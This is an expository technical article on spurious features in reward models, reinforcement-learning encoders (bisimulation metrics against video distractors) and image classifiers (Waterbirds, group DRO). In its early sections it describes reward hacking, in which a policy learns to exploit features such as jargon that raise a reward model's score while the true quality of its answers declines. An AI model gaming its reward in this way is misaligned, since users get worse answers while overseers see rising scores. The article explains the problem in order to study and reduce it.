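# Reward-relevant and spurious features in learned representations, and how to exclude the spurious ones

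## What makes a feature relevant to reward or spurious

Many AI systems learn from reward, a number that stands for how well the system did. For some tasks, a program can compute that number. For others, such as answering questions helpfully, nobody can write the formula, so people pick the better of two answers and a network learns to predict their picks. In both cases, the system builds an internal description of its inputs, which can include features that correlated with reward during training but have nothing to do with what the designers wanted. Researchers call these features spurious. A system that relies on them can pass its tests and then fail when they stop correlating with reward.

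A plain answer to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" is that exercise helps keep blood pressure and body weight healthy. A worse answer makes the same point with "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built 100 such pairs, each with a plain answer and a rewrite full of jargon. They compared the scores of four reward models (networks that learn from human comparisons to score answers) with the majority vote of three human raters. On average, the models disagreed with the raters on more than half of the pairs, and they favoured the jargon far more often than the raters did.

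The training data probably explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models apparently turned this slight preference into a strong one. Across the five features in the study, the presence of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's choices on the same pairs.

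### From the true objective to a score

The true objective is what the designers want the system to achieve. A computer can't read that objective directly, so training uses a reward signal instead, such as points in a game, a sensor's distance reading, or a human label. The policy is the system that chooses actions or writes answers and learns to earn reward. When the signal consists of human comparisons, developers usually train a reward model on them and use its score as the policy's reward.

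According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's final hidden state into a single number. This hidden state is the representation, the vector of numbers that a network computes from an input before it makes its prediction or choice. The part of the network that produces this vector is the encoder, and the small final part that turns it into a score or an action is the head.

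Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high reward but does badly on the true objective. Spurious features can cause this. For example, if jargon raises the score, training will push the policy towards jargon. Lambert writes that in such a run, the reward typically keeps climbing while the quality of the answers improves for a time and then declines. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score doesn't match the true objective.

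### Four kinds of feature

We can classify the features of an input by whether they bear on the true objective and by whether they cause the reward signal, only correlate with it, or do neither.

| Kind | Bears on the true objective | Relation to the reward signal in training | Example in a written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Yes | Causes it, if raters notice | Correct facts |
| Swaying | No | Causes it | A list that raters like and the question does not need |
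| Coincidental | No | Accompanies it | Jargon that happens to come with well-informed answers |
| Distractor | No | None | Whether the first letter is a vowel |

Swaying and coincidental features are both spurious, because both predict the signal without bearing on the objective. The line between spurious features and distractors is less sharp than it looks in the table, because a distractor in a small dataset may correlate with the labels by chance, which makes it coincidental for the purposes of training.

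Methods for excluding features differ in how far down this table they still work. Removing distractors helps because it leaves the network with less to process, but a method that removes every distractor can still keep all the features whose correlation with reward is spurious.

Swaying features are the hardest to exclude because they cause the label. The ideal experiment is to change one feature of an answer, leave everything else alone and ask the raters again. This exposes a coincidental feature, because the ratings stay the same. But changing a swaying feature moves the ratings, just as changing a core feature would, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. Collecting more labels from the same raters only reinforces the mistaken conclusion that the swaying feature is core.

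There is good evidence that raters do have such tastes. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that both people and GPT-4, used as a judge, favour longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, GPT-4 usually more strongly. The pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made also help to separate the two spurious kinds. When they isolated jargon, so that the two answers differed in little else, people's liking for it was weaker than in the training data, which suggests that jargon had mostly been keeping good company there. With lists the opposite happened: isolated, they drew people more strongly than before. (The study's own suggestion is that a feature becomes more noticeable once it stands alone, so the inference is not watertight.)

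Whether a list is core or swaying depends on what the designers want, which can't be determined from any set of labels. Theoretical work tends to avoid this problem. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that spurious features can influence annotators, but assume that human preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change. Their proofs rely on this assumption, so they don't cover swaying features.

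### How comparisons become a reward

Nearly all reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which converts two scores into the probability of a choice:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are two answers to it, $r$ is the score, and $a \succ b$ means that the rater prefers $a$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the scores are equal, the probability that the rater prefers $a$ is 0.5, and if $a$ scores 2 points higher, it is about 0.88. As Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability.

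Training then looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Write $y_c$ for the answer that the rater chose and $y_r$ for the one the rater rejected. The loss for one comparison is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is close to 0 when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and larger when the rejected answer scores higher. Training adjusts the encoder and the head together to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. The formula does not include the rater's reasons for choosing an answer.

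### Two features that always occur together

In a toy case, each answer is described only by the number of correct facts and the number of technical terms it contains. Reward F counts the facts, and reward T counts the terms. In the training data, the two numbers happen to be equal for every answer.

| Comparison | Chosen answer (facts, terms) | Rejected answer (facts, terms) | Lead under F | Lead under T |
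|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Training 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New pair, better answer first | 3, 0 | 1, 3 | 2 | −3 |

F and T give the same leads on the training rows, so they have the same average loss, about 0.25. On the new pair, F gives the better answer an 88% chance of winning, but T gives it about 5%.

The training loss is the same for every mixture that puts weight $w$ on facts and $1-w$ on terms. The better answer in the new pair leads by $5w-3$ points, so the ranking is correct only if more than 60% of the weight is on facts. Plain gradient descent with both weights starting at zero always changes them by equal amounts, so it ends with an even split and ranks the new pair incorrectly. A deep network need not split the weight evenly, and tends to rely more on whichever feature is easier to extract.

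More data of the same kind would not help, since every new row would have equal numbers too. A cleverer algorithm would not help either, because any built-in preference for facts over terms would come from its designer and not from the table. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states the general rule that nobody can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated factors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about reward models, where many reward functions explain the same preference data and a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

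Perfect correlation is rare in practice, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar concede. Strong correlation still leaves a few informative comparisons, but finding them takes a great many examples.

### Where the missing information can come from

In the toy case, one more comparison can be enough to separate F from T. The rater chooses between an answer with one fact and no terms and an answer with one term and no facts. If the rater picks the answer with the fact, the loss on this row is 0.31 under F and 1.31 under T, and training moves towards F. But a rater who is impressed by technical terms will pick the other answer, which swaps the two losses and moves training towards T, the wrong reward. Breaking the correlation therefore deals with coincidental features, but for swaying features someone also has to supply a judgement that does not come from the raters' first impressions.

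The extra row is an intervention because somebody deliberately produces an answer that would rarely occur in ordinary use. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting preference data this way, and also mention data from several environments. If facts and terms occur together in one environment but not in another, a reward that works in both is more likely to depend on facts.

Labels can also include the reason for a choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) pairs each choice with a written reason, such as "avoids collisions", and training ties the score to features that match the reason. Under distribution shift (a change between training and use in how often features occur, or occur together), this method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the methods it was compared with. A reason could in principle reveal a feature that sways the rater,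 provided the rater knows about it and admits to it.

Researchers can also list the suspected spurious features by hand. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) starts with a list of surface features that a program can count, including characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and corrects for them in an already trained reward model. This works on swaying features as well as coincidental ones, because the researchers decide that exclamation marks should not matter, but it cannot correct for a feature that nobody has thought to list.

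### Out of the representation, or only out of the score

Suppose the designers have decided that jargon should not affect the score. A linear head computes the score as $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the representation and $w$ is a list of weights, so the difference in score between answers $a$ and $b$ is $w \cdot (h_a - h_b)$. Jargon does not affect this difference if the encoder leaves it out of $h$, or if $h$ encodes it along a direction to which the head gives no weight.

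Removing jargon from the representation is stricter than changing only the head, because no head can then use it, including one trained later on new data. But removal also prevents legitimate uses (a cardiologist may want the technical term), and if jargon and expertise are closely correlated, removing one is likely to damage the other. Changing only the head is less disruptive, but the information remains in the representation, and further training can put weight on it again.

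Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared three designs using two simulated groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. The groups also tended to write different types of prompt, so prompt type was a spurious clue to how a rater would judge. The basic model took the rater's goal as an extra input. The second design used one shared representation with a separate head for each goal. The third added an adversary, a small network trained to predict the rater's goal from the representation, while the encoder was trained to make that prediction fail. On test pairs where prompt type and goal did not match, separate heads beat the basic model, and adding the adversary improved accuracy further, especially when the confounding was strong. When type and goal matched in every training example, the limit from the toy table applied to all three designs, and their accuracy fell to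 just under 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

A design can also combine the two approaches. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the representation into causal and non-causal factors and requires that the score not change with the non-causal ones, such as length or style. It defines non-causal factors in terms of the true reward, so the definition covers swaying features. But training may not be able to find them, because it uses only the labels.

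### Three tests

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparison pairs in which a reward model scores the preferred item higher. Developers usually measure it first on held-out pairs, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. This detects little besides overfitting. F and T would both score 100% on held-out pairs like those in the toy table. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots that did very well on held-out pairs but still led to poor policies.

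A harder test measures accuracy on pairs in which the correlation is absent or reversed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets in which two qualities of an answer, truthfulness and instruction-following, were correlated at levels from 0 to 0.9. Across that range, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on held-out pairs, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs with a negative correlation. Both qualities counted towards the reward, so a model can go wrong merely by giving them the wrong weights.

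Real data can also supply reversed pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes 1,000 comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will fail nearly all of them. However, the tester has to know which correlation to reverse.

The remaining test uses counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ in one chosen feature and are otherwise as alike as possible. The average change in score across such pairs is the causal effect of the feature on the score. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how easily this goes wrong when a language model writes the pairs. They took film reviews that began with a vowel, put typos into 30% of the words, and measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which ought to be about zero. One of these reviews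 scored −7.6. GPT-4o was told to change only the opening but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A naive comparison would attribute those 2 points to the vowel. The paper's remedy is to have the model rewrite its output to begin with a vowel again, then compare the two rewrites. Both scored −5.6, so the measured effect was zero. The correction is sound if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score separately from the feature under test.

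Counterfactual pairs can show that a score depends on a feature, but not whether it should. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore ask people to judge the same pairs and count how often the reward models disagree with them. This works for jargon, but human agreement is a weak check on a feature that also sways people. For lists, the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate of the five features, because people liked the lists too.

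All these tests also score existing answers, whereas a policy in training writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed distribution of answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that shifted the policy onto another spurious feature, or from one that overshot and made the answers worse. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. Their solution is to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and track several features of its answers, including some the correction did not target.

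## A simulated robot in front of a moving video

Distractors ought to be the easiest features to exclude, since using them does not improve a network's performance in training. The usual test uses the DeepMind Control Suite, which simulates simple machines, such as a two-legged walker or a pole balanced on a cart, and gives a reward at each step for walking or balancing. In this test, the policy receives only camera images, and researchers replace the plain background with ordinary video, often footage of cars on a road.

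The video affects neither the robot nor the reward, but it fills most of the image. In the version used in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), the background takes up 92.6% of the pixels for the walker and 98.3% for the pole on the cart. This is bad for reconstruction, a common way of training an encoder in which a second network has to redraw the image from the representation. Since most of the image is traffic, the representation ends up holding mostly information about the traffic.

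### A hidden state in two parts

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state and the policy chooses an action. The state and action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state.

An exogenous block MDP is a special case that fits the video test. Behind each image $x$ lies a hidden state $z$, and no two hidden states can produce the same image, so in principle an encoder can recover the state. (Three successive frames count as one image here, which makes speed visible.) The hidden state splits into $z = (s, \xi)$, where $s$ is the robot's pose and speed and $\xi$ is noise, in this case the number of the video frame. The two parts evolve separately:

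$$p(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

The action $a$ moves the robot but does not affect the video, and the video does not affect the robot. The reward depends only on $s$ and $a$. For a clip of $N$ frames, $\xi$ counts up to the last frame and then restarts. The ideal encoder would return $s$ and drop $\xi$.

### The bisimulation metric

The training data do not label which part of an image is robot and which is noise. The bisimulation metric gets round this by defining a distance between images purely in terms of what happens next. Two images are close if every action brings similar rewards from both and leads to similar situations:

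$$d(x_1,x_2) = \max_{a}\Big( |R(x_1,a) - R(x_2,a)| + \gamma\, W_1(d)\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,a),\, P(\cdot \mid x_2,a)\big)\Big)$$

$R$ is the reward and $P$ is the distribution of the next image. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1 and makes later differences count for less. $W_1(d)$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where $d$ measures the distance between images.

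Since $d$ appears on both sides, the distances are computed in rounds. They all start at 0, and each round puts the current distances into the right-hand side to get new ones. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the changes shrink and the distances converge to a single solution.

Two frames show the walker in the same upright pose, with a city street behind it in frame A and a tunnel in frame B. In the first round, the reward gap is 0 because the reward depends only on the pose and the action, and the next-state term is 0 because every distance starts at 0. In the second round, the rewards are still equal. Any given action leads from A and from B to the same distribution of poses, although the backgrounds still differ. We can therefore match each possible successor of A with a successor of B that has the same pose. Each matched pair has distance 0 from the previous round, so the next-state term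 is 0 again. The same argument applies to every later round, and $d(A,B) = 0$. Luo and colleagues prove that this holds in any exogenous block MDP.

Frame C shows the walker lying on the ground in front of the street. Suppose the upright walker earns 1 per step and the fallen one 0, and, for simplicity, both stay as they are whatever the policy does. Their rewards then differ by 1 at every step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the distance $D$ between the upright and fallen states satisfies $D = 1 + 0.99D$, which gives $D = 100$. An encoder whose distances match the metric has to give A and B the same representation and put C far from both, even though A shares its background with C and not with B.

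A policy also loses nothing when the encoder merges images at distance 0, because the distance between two images is an upper limit on how much their best achievable future reward can differ.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

The exact metric is impractical for images. It needs a maximum over all actions, of which a robot with continuous controls has infinitely many, and a transport problem for every pair of images. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced a trainable approximation called Deep Bisimulation for Control. Besides the encoder and the policy, it uses a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. Training repeats five steps:

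1. The encoder turns the current image into a representation $z$, the policy chooses an action, and the program stores the image, action, reward and next image.
2. The program draws a batch of stored steps and shuffles a copy, which gives every step a random partner.
3. A standard algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC) updates the policy and its critic, a network that estimates future reward. The critic's error also adjusts the encoder.
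4. The encoder is updated so that the distance between partners moves towards their reward gap plus the discounted distance between their predicted next representations.
5. The dynamics model is updated so that its predictions better match the representations of the images that actually came next.

The fourth step minimises this loss:

$$J = \Big( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j)\big) \Big)^2$$

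$\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two representations, and $\hat P$ is the dynamics model. A bar over a representation means that the update treats it as fixed. The dynamics model outputs Gaussian distributions, for which $W_2$, a distance related to $W_1$, has a simple formula based on their means and spreads.

Suppose frames A and B are paired early in training. Their rewards are equal, their representations are 3 apart, and their predicted next representations are 2 apart. The target distance is $0 + 0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$, so the loss is $(3 - 1.98)^2 \approx 1.04$, and the update moves the representations of A and B closer together. The frames that follow A and B also show an upright robot in front of a street and a tunnel, so updates on those frames bring their representations closer too. That lowers the target for A and B, and the representation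 gradually stops encoding the video.

Zhang and colleagues reported that their method worked substantially better in front of natural video than reconstruction or contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to recognise which inputs belong together. Their encoder also kept working when it was trained with coloured circles drifting behind the robot and video then replaced the circles. They also tested the method on a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles, where clouds, shadows and buildings were the distractors. Their car covered an average of 179 metres per episode, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, a rival method, although DeepMDP's crashes were milder. The driving curves come from only three training runs per method.

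*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) describes two weaknesses of the loss that the exact metric does not have. If a robot earns reward only when it finishes a task and has not yet finished one, nearly all reward gaps are 0. An encoder that maps every image to the same point then has a loss of about 0 but is useless. In the opposite failure, the representations grow without limit because the loss does not cap their size. The paper's remedies include capping the size and adding a reward for transitions that the dynamics model predicts badly, which encourages exploration.

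### Predicting instead of measuring distances

DeepMDP, from 2019, relies on a similar idea but does not compare pairs of images. As Luo and colleagues implement it, two losses train the encoder $\phi$ alongside the usual SAC loss:

$$J_{\text{reward}} = \big(\hat R(\phi(x),a) - r\big)^2, \qquad J_{\text{self}} = -\log \hat P\big(\bar\phi(x') \mid \phi(x), a\big)$$

The reward loss is small when a head can predict the reward from the representation and the action. The self-prediction loss is small when a dynamics model can predict the representation of the next image $x'$. Neither prediction requires information about the video, so both losses can be as small with a representation that contains only the pose as with one that also contains the background.

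In theory, this guarantee is weaker than the metric's, because the exact metric requires A and B to coincide, whereas the prediction losses only allow it. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that an encoder that preserves the full history of images also satisfies the requirement of predicting rewards and its own next output. A video that plays in a fixed order is easy to predict, so an encoder could keep it with little added prediction error. Something else, such as limited capacity in the representation, has to exclude the video.

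Another family of methods selects features by whether the policy can control them. In inverse dynamics, a network receives the representations of two successive images and must predict which action the policy took in between. Training favours the robot's joints over the passing traffic because the joints reveal the action and the traffic usually does not. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add such a network to Deep Bisimulation for Control, partly because it works without any reward. Control is too narrow a criterion to use alone, since a driving policy needs to represent traffic lights even though it has little control over them.

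### A comparison across 370 settings

By 2025 there were several competing versions of the metric. Most papers had tested them with greyscale video backgrounds and reported only the reward the policy earned. They had also combined the metric with other losses, so it was hard to tell which part was responsible for the results.

Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods with two baselines, plain SAC and DeepMDP. The metric methods were:

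- Deep Bisimulation for Control
- DBC-normed, a version of it with Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's cap on size
- MICo, which compares sampled next images instead of solving a transport problem
- SimSR, which builds on MICo and measures the angle between representations
- RAP, which uses a better estimate of the reward gap

The experiments used 14 tasks with images and 20 in which the policy received the robot's positions and speeds directly, mixed with random numbers as noise. Varying the kind and amount of noise produced 370 settings in total. Each image setting had five training runs, and each of the others had 12.

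They also measured directly how well an encoder filters out noise. For each image, they drew positive examples, which have the same task-relevant state but different noise, and negative examples, which are other images that the policy encounters. If $\text{Pos}$ and $\text{Neg}$ are the average distances from the original image to each group in the representation, the denoising factor is

$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}$$

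The factor is 1 for an encoder that ignores the noise completely, and 0 if changing the background moves the representation as far as switching to a random image does. It is 0.6 if the average distance is 1 for positive examples and 4 for negative examples.

Deep Bisimulation for Control consistently came last. SimSR did best in most of the tasks without images, and RAP in most of those with images. Both baselines were competitive, though papers on metric methods often leave them out. RAP's success is doubtful evidence for metric learning. Luo and colleagues ran it with the settings from its published code, and they note that one value is so small that it almost disables the metric learning.

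This contradicts the 2020 results. The study does not identify the cause, but it shows that details unrelated to the metric can determine the ranking. The table gives average rewards, out of a maximum of 1,000, for three of the harder tasks without images, at the highest noise level. The second number in each cell is the result after adding layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the numbers in the representation to a common mean and spread.

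| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | Deep Bisimulation for Control | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run | 635 / 535 | 348 / 776 | 24 / 343 | 761 / 762 |
| Quadruped, run | 234 / 484 | 381 / 891 | 220 / 291 | 847 / 833 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 178 / 496 | 168 / 926 | 98 / 96 | 885 / 917 |

This one change brings DeepMDP from far behind SimSR to level with it. SimSR already has its own normalisation step and a self-prediction loss. When Luo and colleagues removed that loss, SimSR's performance fell sharply. Much of the apparent benefit of a better metric therefore came from normalisation and self-prediction, which DeepMDP can use too.

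To isolate the metric's effect, they trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone. A SAC agent collected the data, but its policy never used this encoder, so differences in behaviour could not distort the comparison. On the six tasks they chose, the metric losses filtered out some noise, but less than self-prediction alone did. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not improve the denoising factor further. The metric also takes more computing time. In the image tasks, an update took twice as long as SAC's for Deep Bisimulation for Control and 1.44 times as long for DeepMDP.

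The metric has a perfect guarantee but does little in practice. One reason is that all five methods weaken the guarantee by replacing the maximum over actions with the actions that the current policy takes. Suppose two actions are equally good in the long run but one gives its reward sooner. An optimal policy could take one of them in front of the street and the other in front of the tunnel. The immediate rewards for frames A and B would then differ, and so could the distance between the frames, even though the background is irrelevant to the task. The methods also add error by using rewards from old versions of the policy and an imperfect dynamics model.

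The study also raises doubts about the test. Greyscale video, the usual choice, was hardly more difficult than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP. Random noise in each background pixel was the hardest image setting. Every method did poorly on new backgrounds after training in front of a single still picture, presumably because an unchanging background gives the encoder no examples of what to ignore.

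### Repairs and replacements

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to repair the metric in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They object to how the policy-based versions calculate the reward gap. If the policy in each of two states chooses at random between an action with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.5 in both states, so the usual gap is 0, even if the actions are quite different. Their revision, RevBis, calculates the gap for each pair of actions, one from each state, and then averages. In this example the four gaps are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5. RevBis also adjusts the balance between the reward term and the next-state term during training.

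On a reaching task, RevBis raised MICo's score from 307 to 963 and SimSR's from 95 to 857, averaged over three runs. But these tests used the standard backgrounds, so they do not show that RevBis is better at ignoring video. Its formula gives some reason to expect it to be worse at it, because if the policy makes the same random choice in frames A and B, the new gap between them is also 0.5, whereas the old gap was 0.

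In *PAMD*, Roh, Bae and Choi (2026) keep the target metric but change how distance between representations is measured. A small network outputs a matrix $G$ for each pair of representations, and the distance becomes $\sqrt{(z-z')^\top G\,(z-z')}$, so different directions can count for more in different parts of the representation space. They restrict the network to this form because an unrestricted one could learn to output the right distances by itself and leave the encoder untrained. Adding PAMD substantially improved the final performance of several metric methods on visual control tasks.

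Freed and colleagues' method, VIBES, doesn't use distances. It trains an encoder to predict the reward and its own next output, much as DeepMDP does, but adds an adversary that predicts the same output from the full history of images and actions. If the adversary predicts better than the dynamics model, the representation probably lacks something useful, and the loss penalises the difference. To limit capacity, the encoder scales its output to length 1 and adds a fixed amount of noise. On a benchmark with strong visual distractions, VIBES had a significantly higher average reward than earlier methods. On robot manipulation in front of realistic indoor scenes, it did about as well as a version of Dreamer, a leading reconstruction method, while using less than a third as many parameters. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that prediction accounts for most of the benefit.

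Some of this work still uses the metric, but mainly as a theoretical justification. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), for instance, relates its losses to the metric's reward and transition terms in order to limit the error in estimates of future reward.

### When the background predicts reward

In all these tests the video is a distractor, because it has nothing to do with reward. Suppose instead that during training the upright walker received a reward of 1 per step in front of the street but only 0.5 in front of the tunnel. The reward might come from a network that scores the images and happens to score bright ones higher, in which case the background affects the reward. Or the reward might depend on something the camera does not show, such as how slippery the floor is, and the street video happened to play when the floor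 was dry. The background would then be a coincidental feature.

Either way, the reward gap between frames A and B is now 0.5. If each clip keeps playing and the walker stays upright, the gap recurs at every step, so the distance satisfies $D = 0.5 + 0.99D$, which gives $D = 50$. It was 0 when the video was unrelated to reward. The distance between standing and lying on the ground was 100, so the encoder now has to place the two backgrounds half as far apart as those two postures. A more accurate estimate of the metric would not help, because the exact metric also depends on the background once the background predicts the reward signal. DeepMDP has the same problem, since its reward head makes smaller errors if the representation includes the background. So do information bottlenecks, which limit capacity but still favour whatever predicts reward.

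The encoder can also record the background when it makes no difference to the reward for a given pose. Suppose the street always plays while the walker is upright and the tunnel always plays while it is on the ground. Frame B, the upright walker in front of the tunnel, then never occurs in training. The exact metric would still put B at distance 0 from A, but the method has to estimate the metric from the training frames, where upright walkers with streets should be 100 away from fallen walkers with tunnels. An encoder can produce that distance by recording the pose, the background or a mixture of the two, just as facts and technical terms were interchangeable in the toy table.

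In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues seem to promise more. They write that the representation "will be robust to spurious correlations", meaning robust to changes in factors that do not cause the reward, directly or indirectly. They prove that two states have distance 0 if they differ only in a factor that affects neither present nor future reward. The proof is correct for the exact metric, but it does not cover a reward signal that responds to the background, because the background is then one of the signal's causes. It also does not cover an encoder trained on data in which the background always accompanies the pose.

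Luo and colleagues' denoising factor would detect the problem in both cases. Frames A and B are a positive pair, so an encoder that separates them gets a lower score. But the tester must know beforehand which feature should not matter, as with other counterfactual pairs.

Inverse dynamics helps somewhat, because the robot cannot control the video, no matter how well the video predicts reward. It would not exclude a spurious feature that the robot can control, such as a posture that happens to get a high score from the scoring network. Training in several environments could also rule out the street, if the street accompanied high reward in one environment and low reward in another.

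## Birds photographed on the wrong background

The methods tested on simulated robots tend to keep a background when it predicts reward. This problem is simpler to study in image classification, because the label takes the place of the reward signal and researchers can paste any object onto any background. Researchers first tested most methods for excluding spurious features on such composite images.

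Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the best-known test, Waterbirds, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them in front of water or forest. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

| | On water | On land |
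|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. Average accuracy hides these failures, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the network handles worst. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all images, reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group.

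The background here is a coincidental feature, because the species determines the label wherever the bird stands. A second test, Coloured MNIST, makes the spurious feature a better predictor than the core one in training. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) labelled handwritten digits by whether the digit was 5 or more, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, so colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in another and only 10% in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% in the test. A network given the digits in grey was 73.0% accurate in the test.

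### Why the easy feature comes first

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half. A 0 always appeared above a car and a 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Networks trained on the whole image reached 100% by using only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the images left their accuracy essentially unchanged, whereas shuffling the digits reduced it to chance.

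The digit was the more reliable clue in that experiment, but networks also relied on a simple feature in an experiment on artificial data where it was the less reliable one. It could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of the complex features could predict them all. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 5% of new examples wrong. Without that feature in the data, the same networks learned the complex ones and got everything right. The feature is called simple because one straight boundary separates the classes as well as the feature allows, while each complex feature needs a boundary with six pieces.

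This tendency is called simplicity bias. It probably arises because gradient descent makes whichever change reduces the loss fastest. A straight boundary reduces the loss immediately, but a boundary with six pieces reduces it little until several of them are in place. By then the simple feature has removed most of the loss, leaving little to drive further learning. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a small network, in which the weight on the simple feature grows while the weight on the complex one barely moves from its random starting value.

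The bias toward simple rules is often useful, because such rules tend to work on new data, as *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes. It does harm when the simple feature is spurious, because the network then relies on a feature that works in training but fails elsewhere. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, mention networks that were supposed to recognise pneumonia but relied on the metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-rays.

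### Minimising the worst group's loss

In ordinary training on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $g$ for a group, $P_g$ for the images in that group and $\ell$ for the loss on one image. In practice, the program gives each group a weight and raises it exponentially with the group's current loss. It then rescales the group weights to sum to 1 and uses them to update the network. A group with a high loss gains weight until the network does better on it.

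With standard settings, this raised Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only to 76.9%, and it did not help at all on a dataset of celebrity faces. This is because a large network can memorise every training image, including the 56 rare ones. Even the worst group's training loss is then close to zero, although the network may still do badly on new images from that group.

To make memorising harder, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual value, and group DRO reached 84.6%. With the same penalty, ordinary training fell to 21.3% because it fitted the common groups instead of the rare one. They then added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $C$ is a constant. This term is about eight times larger for the smallest group than for the largest, to allow for the smallest group's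 extra overfitting, and it raised group DRO's result to 90.5%.

After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy, against 63.7% for ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Much of the gain came simply from giving the rare groups more influence, since sampling the four groups equally often gave 88.0%. But on a language task, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training and group DRO did much better.

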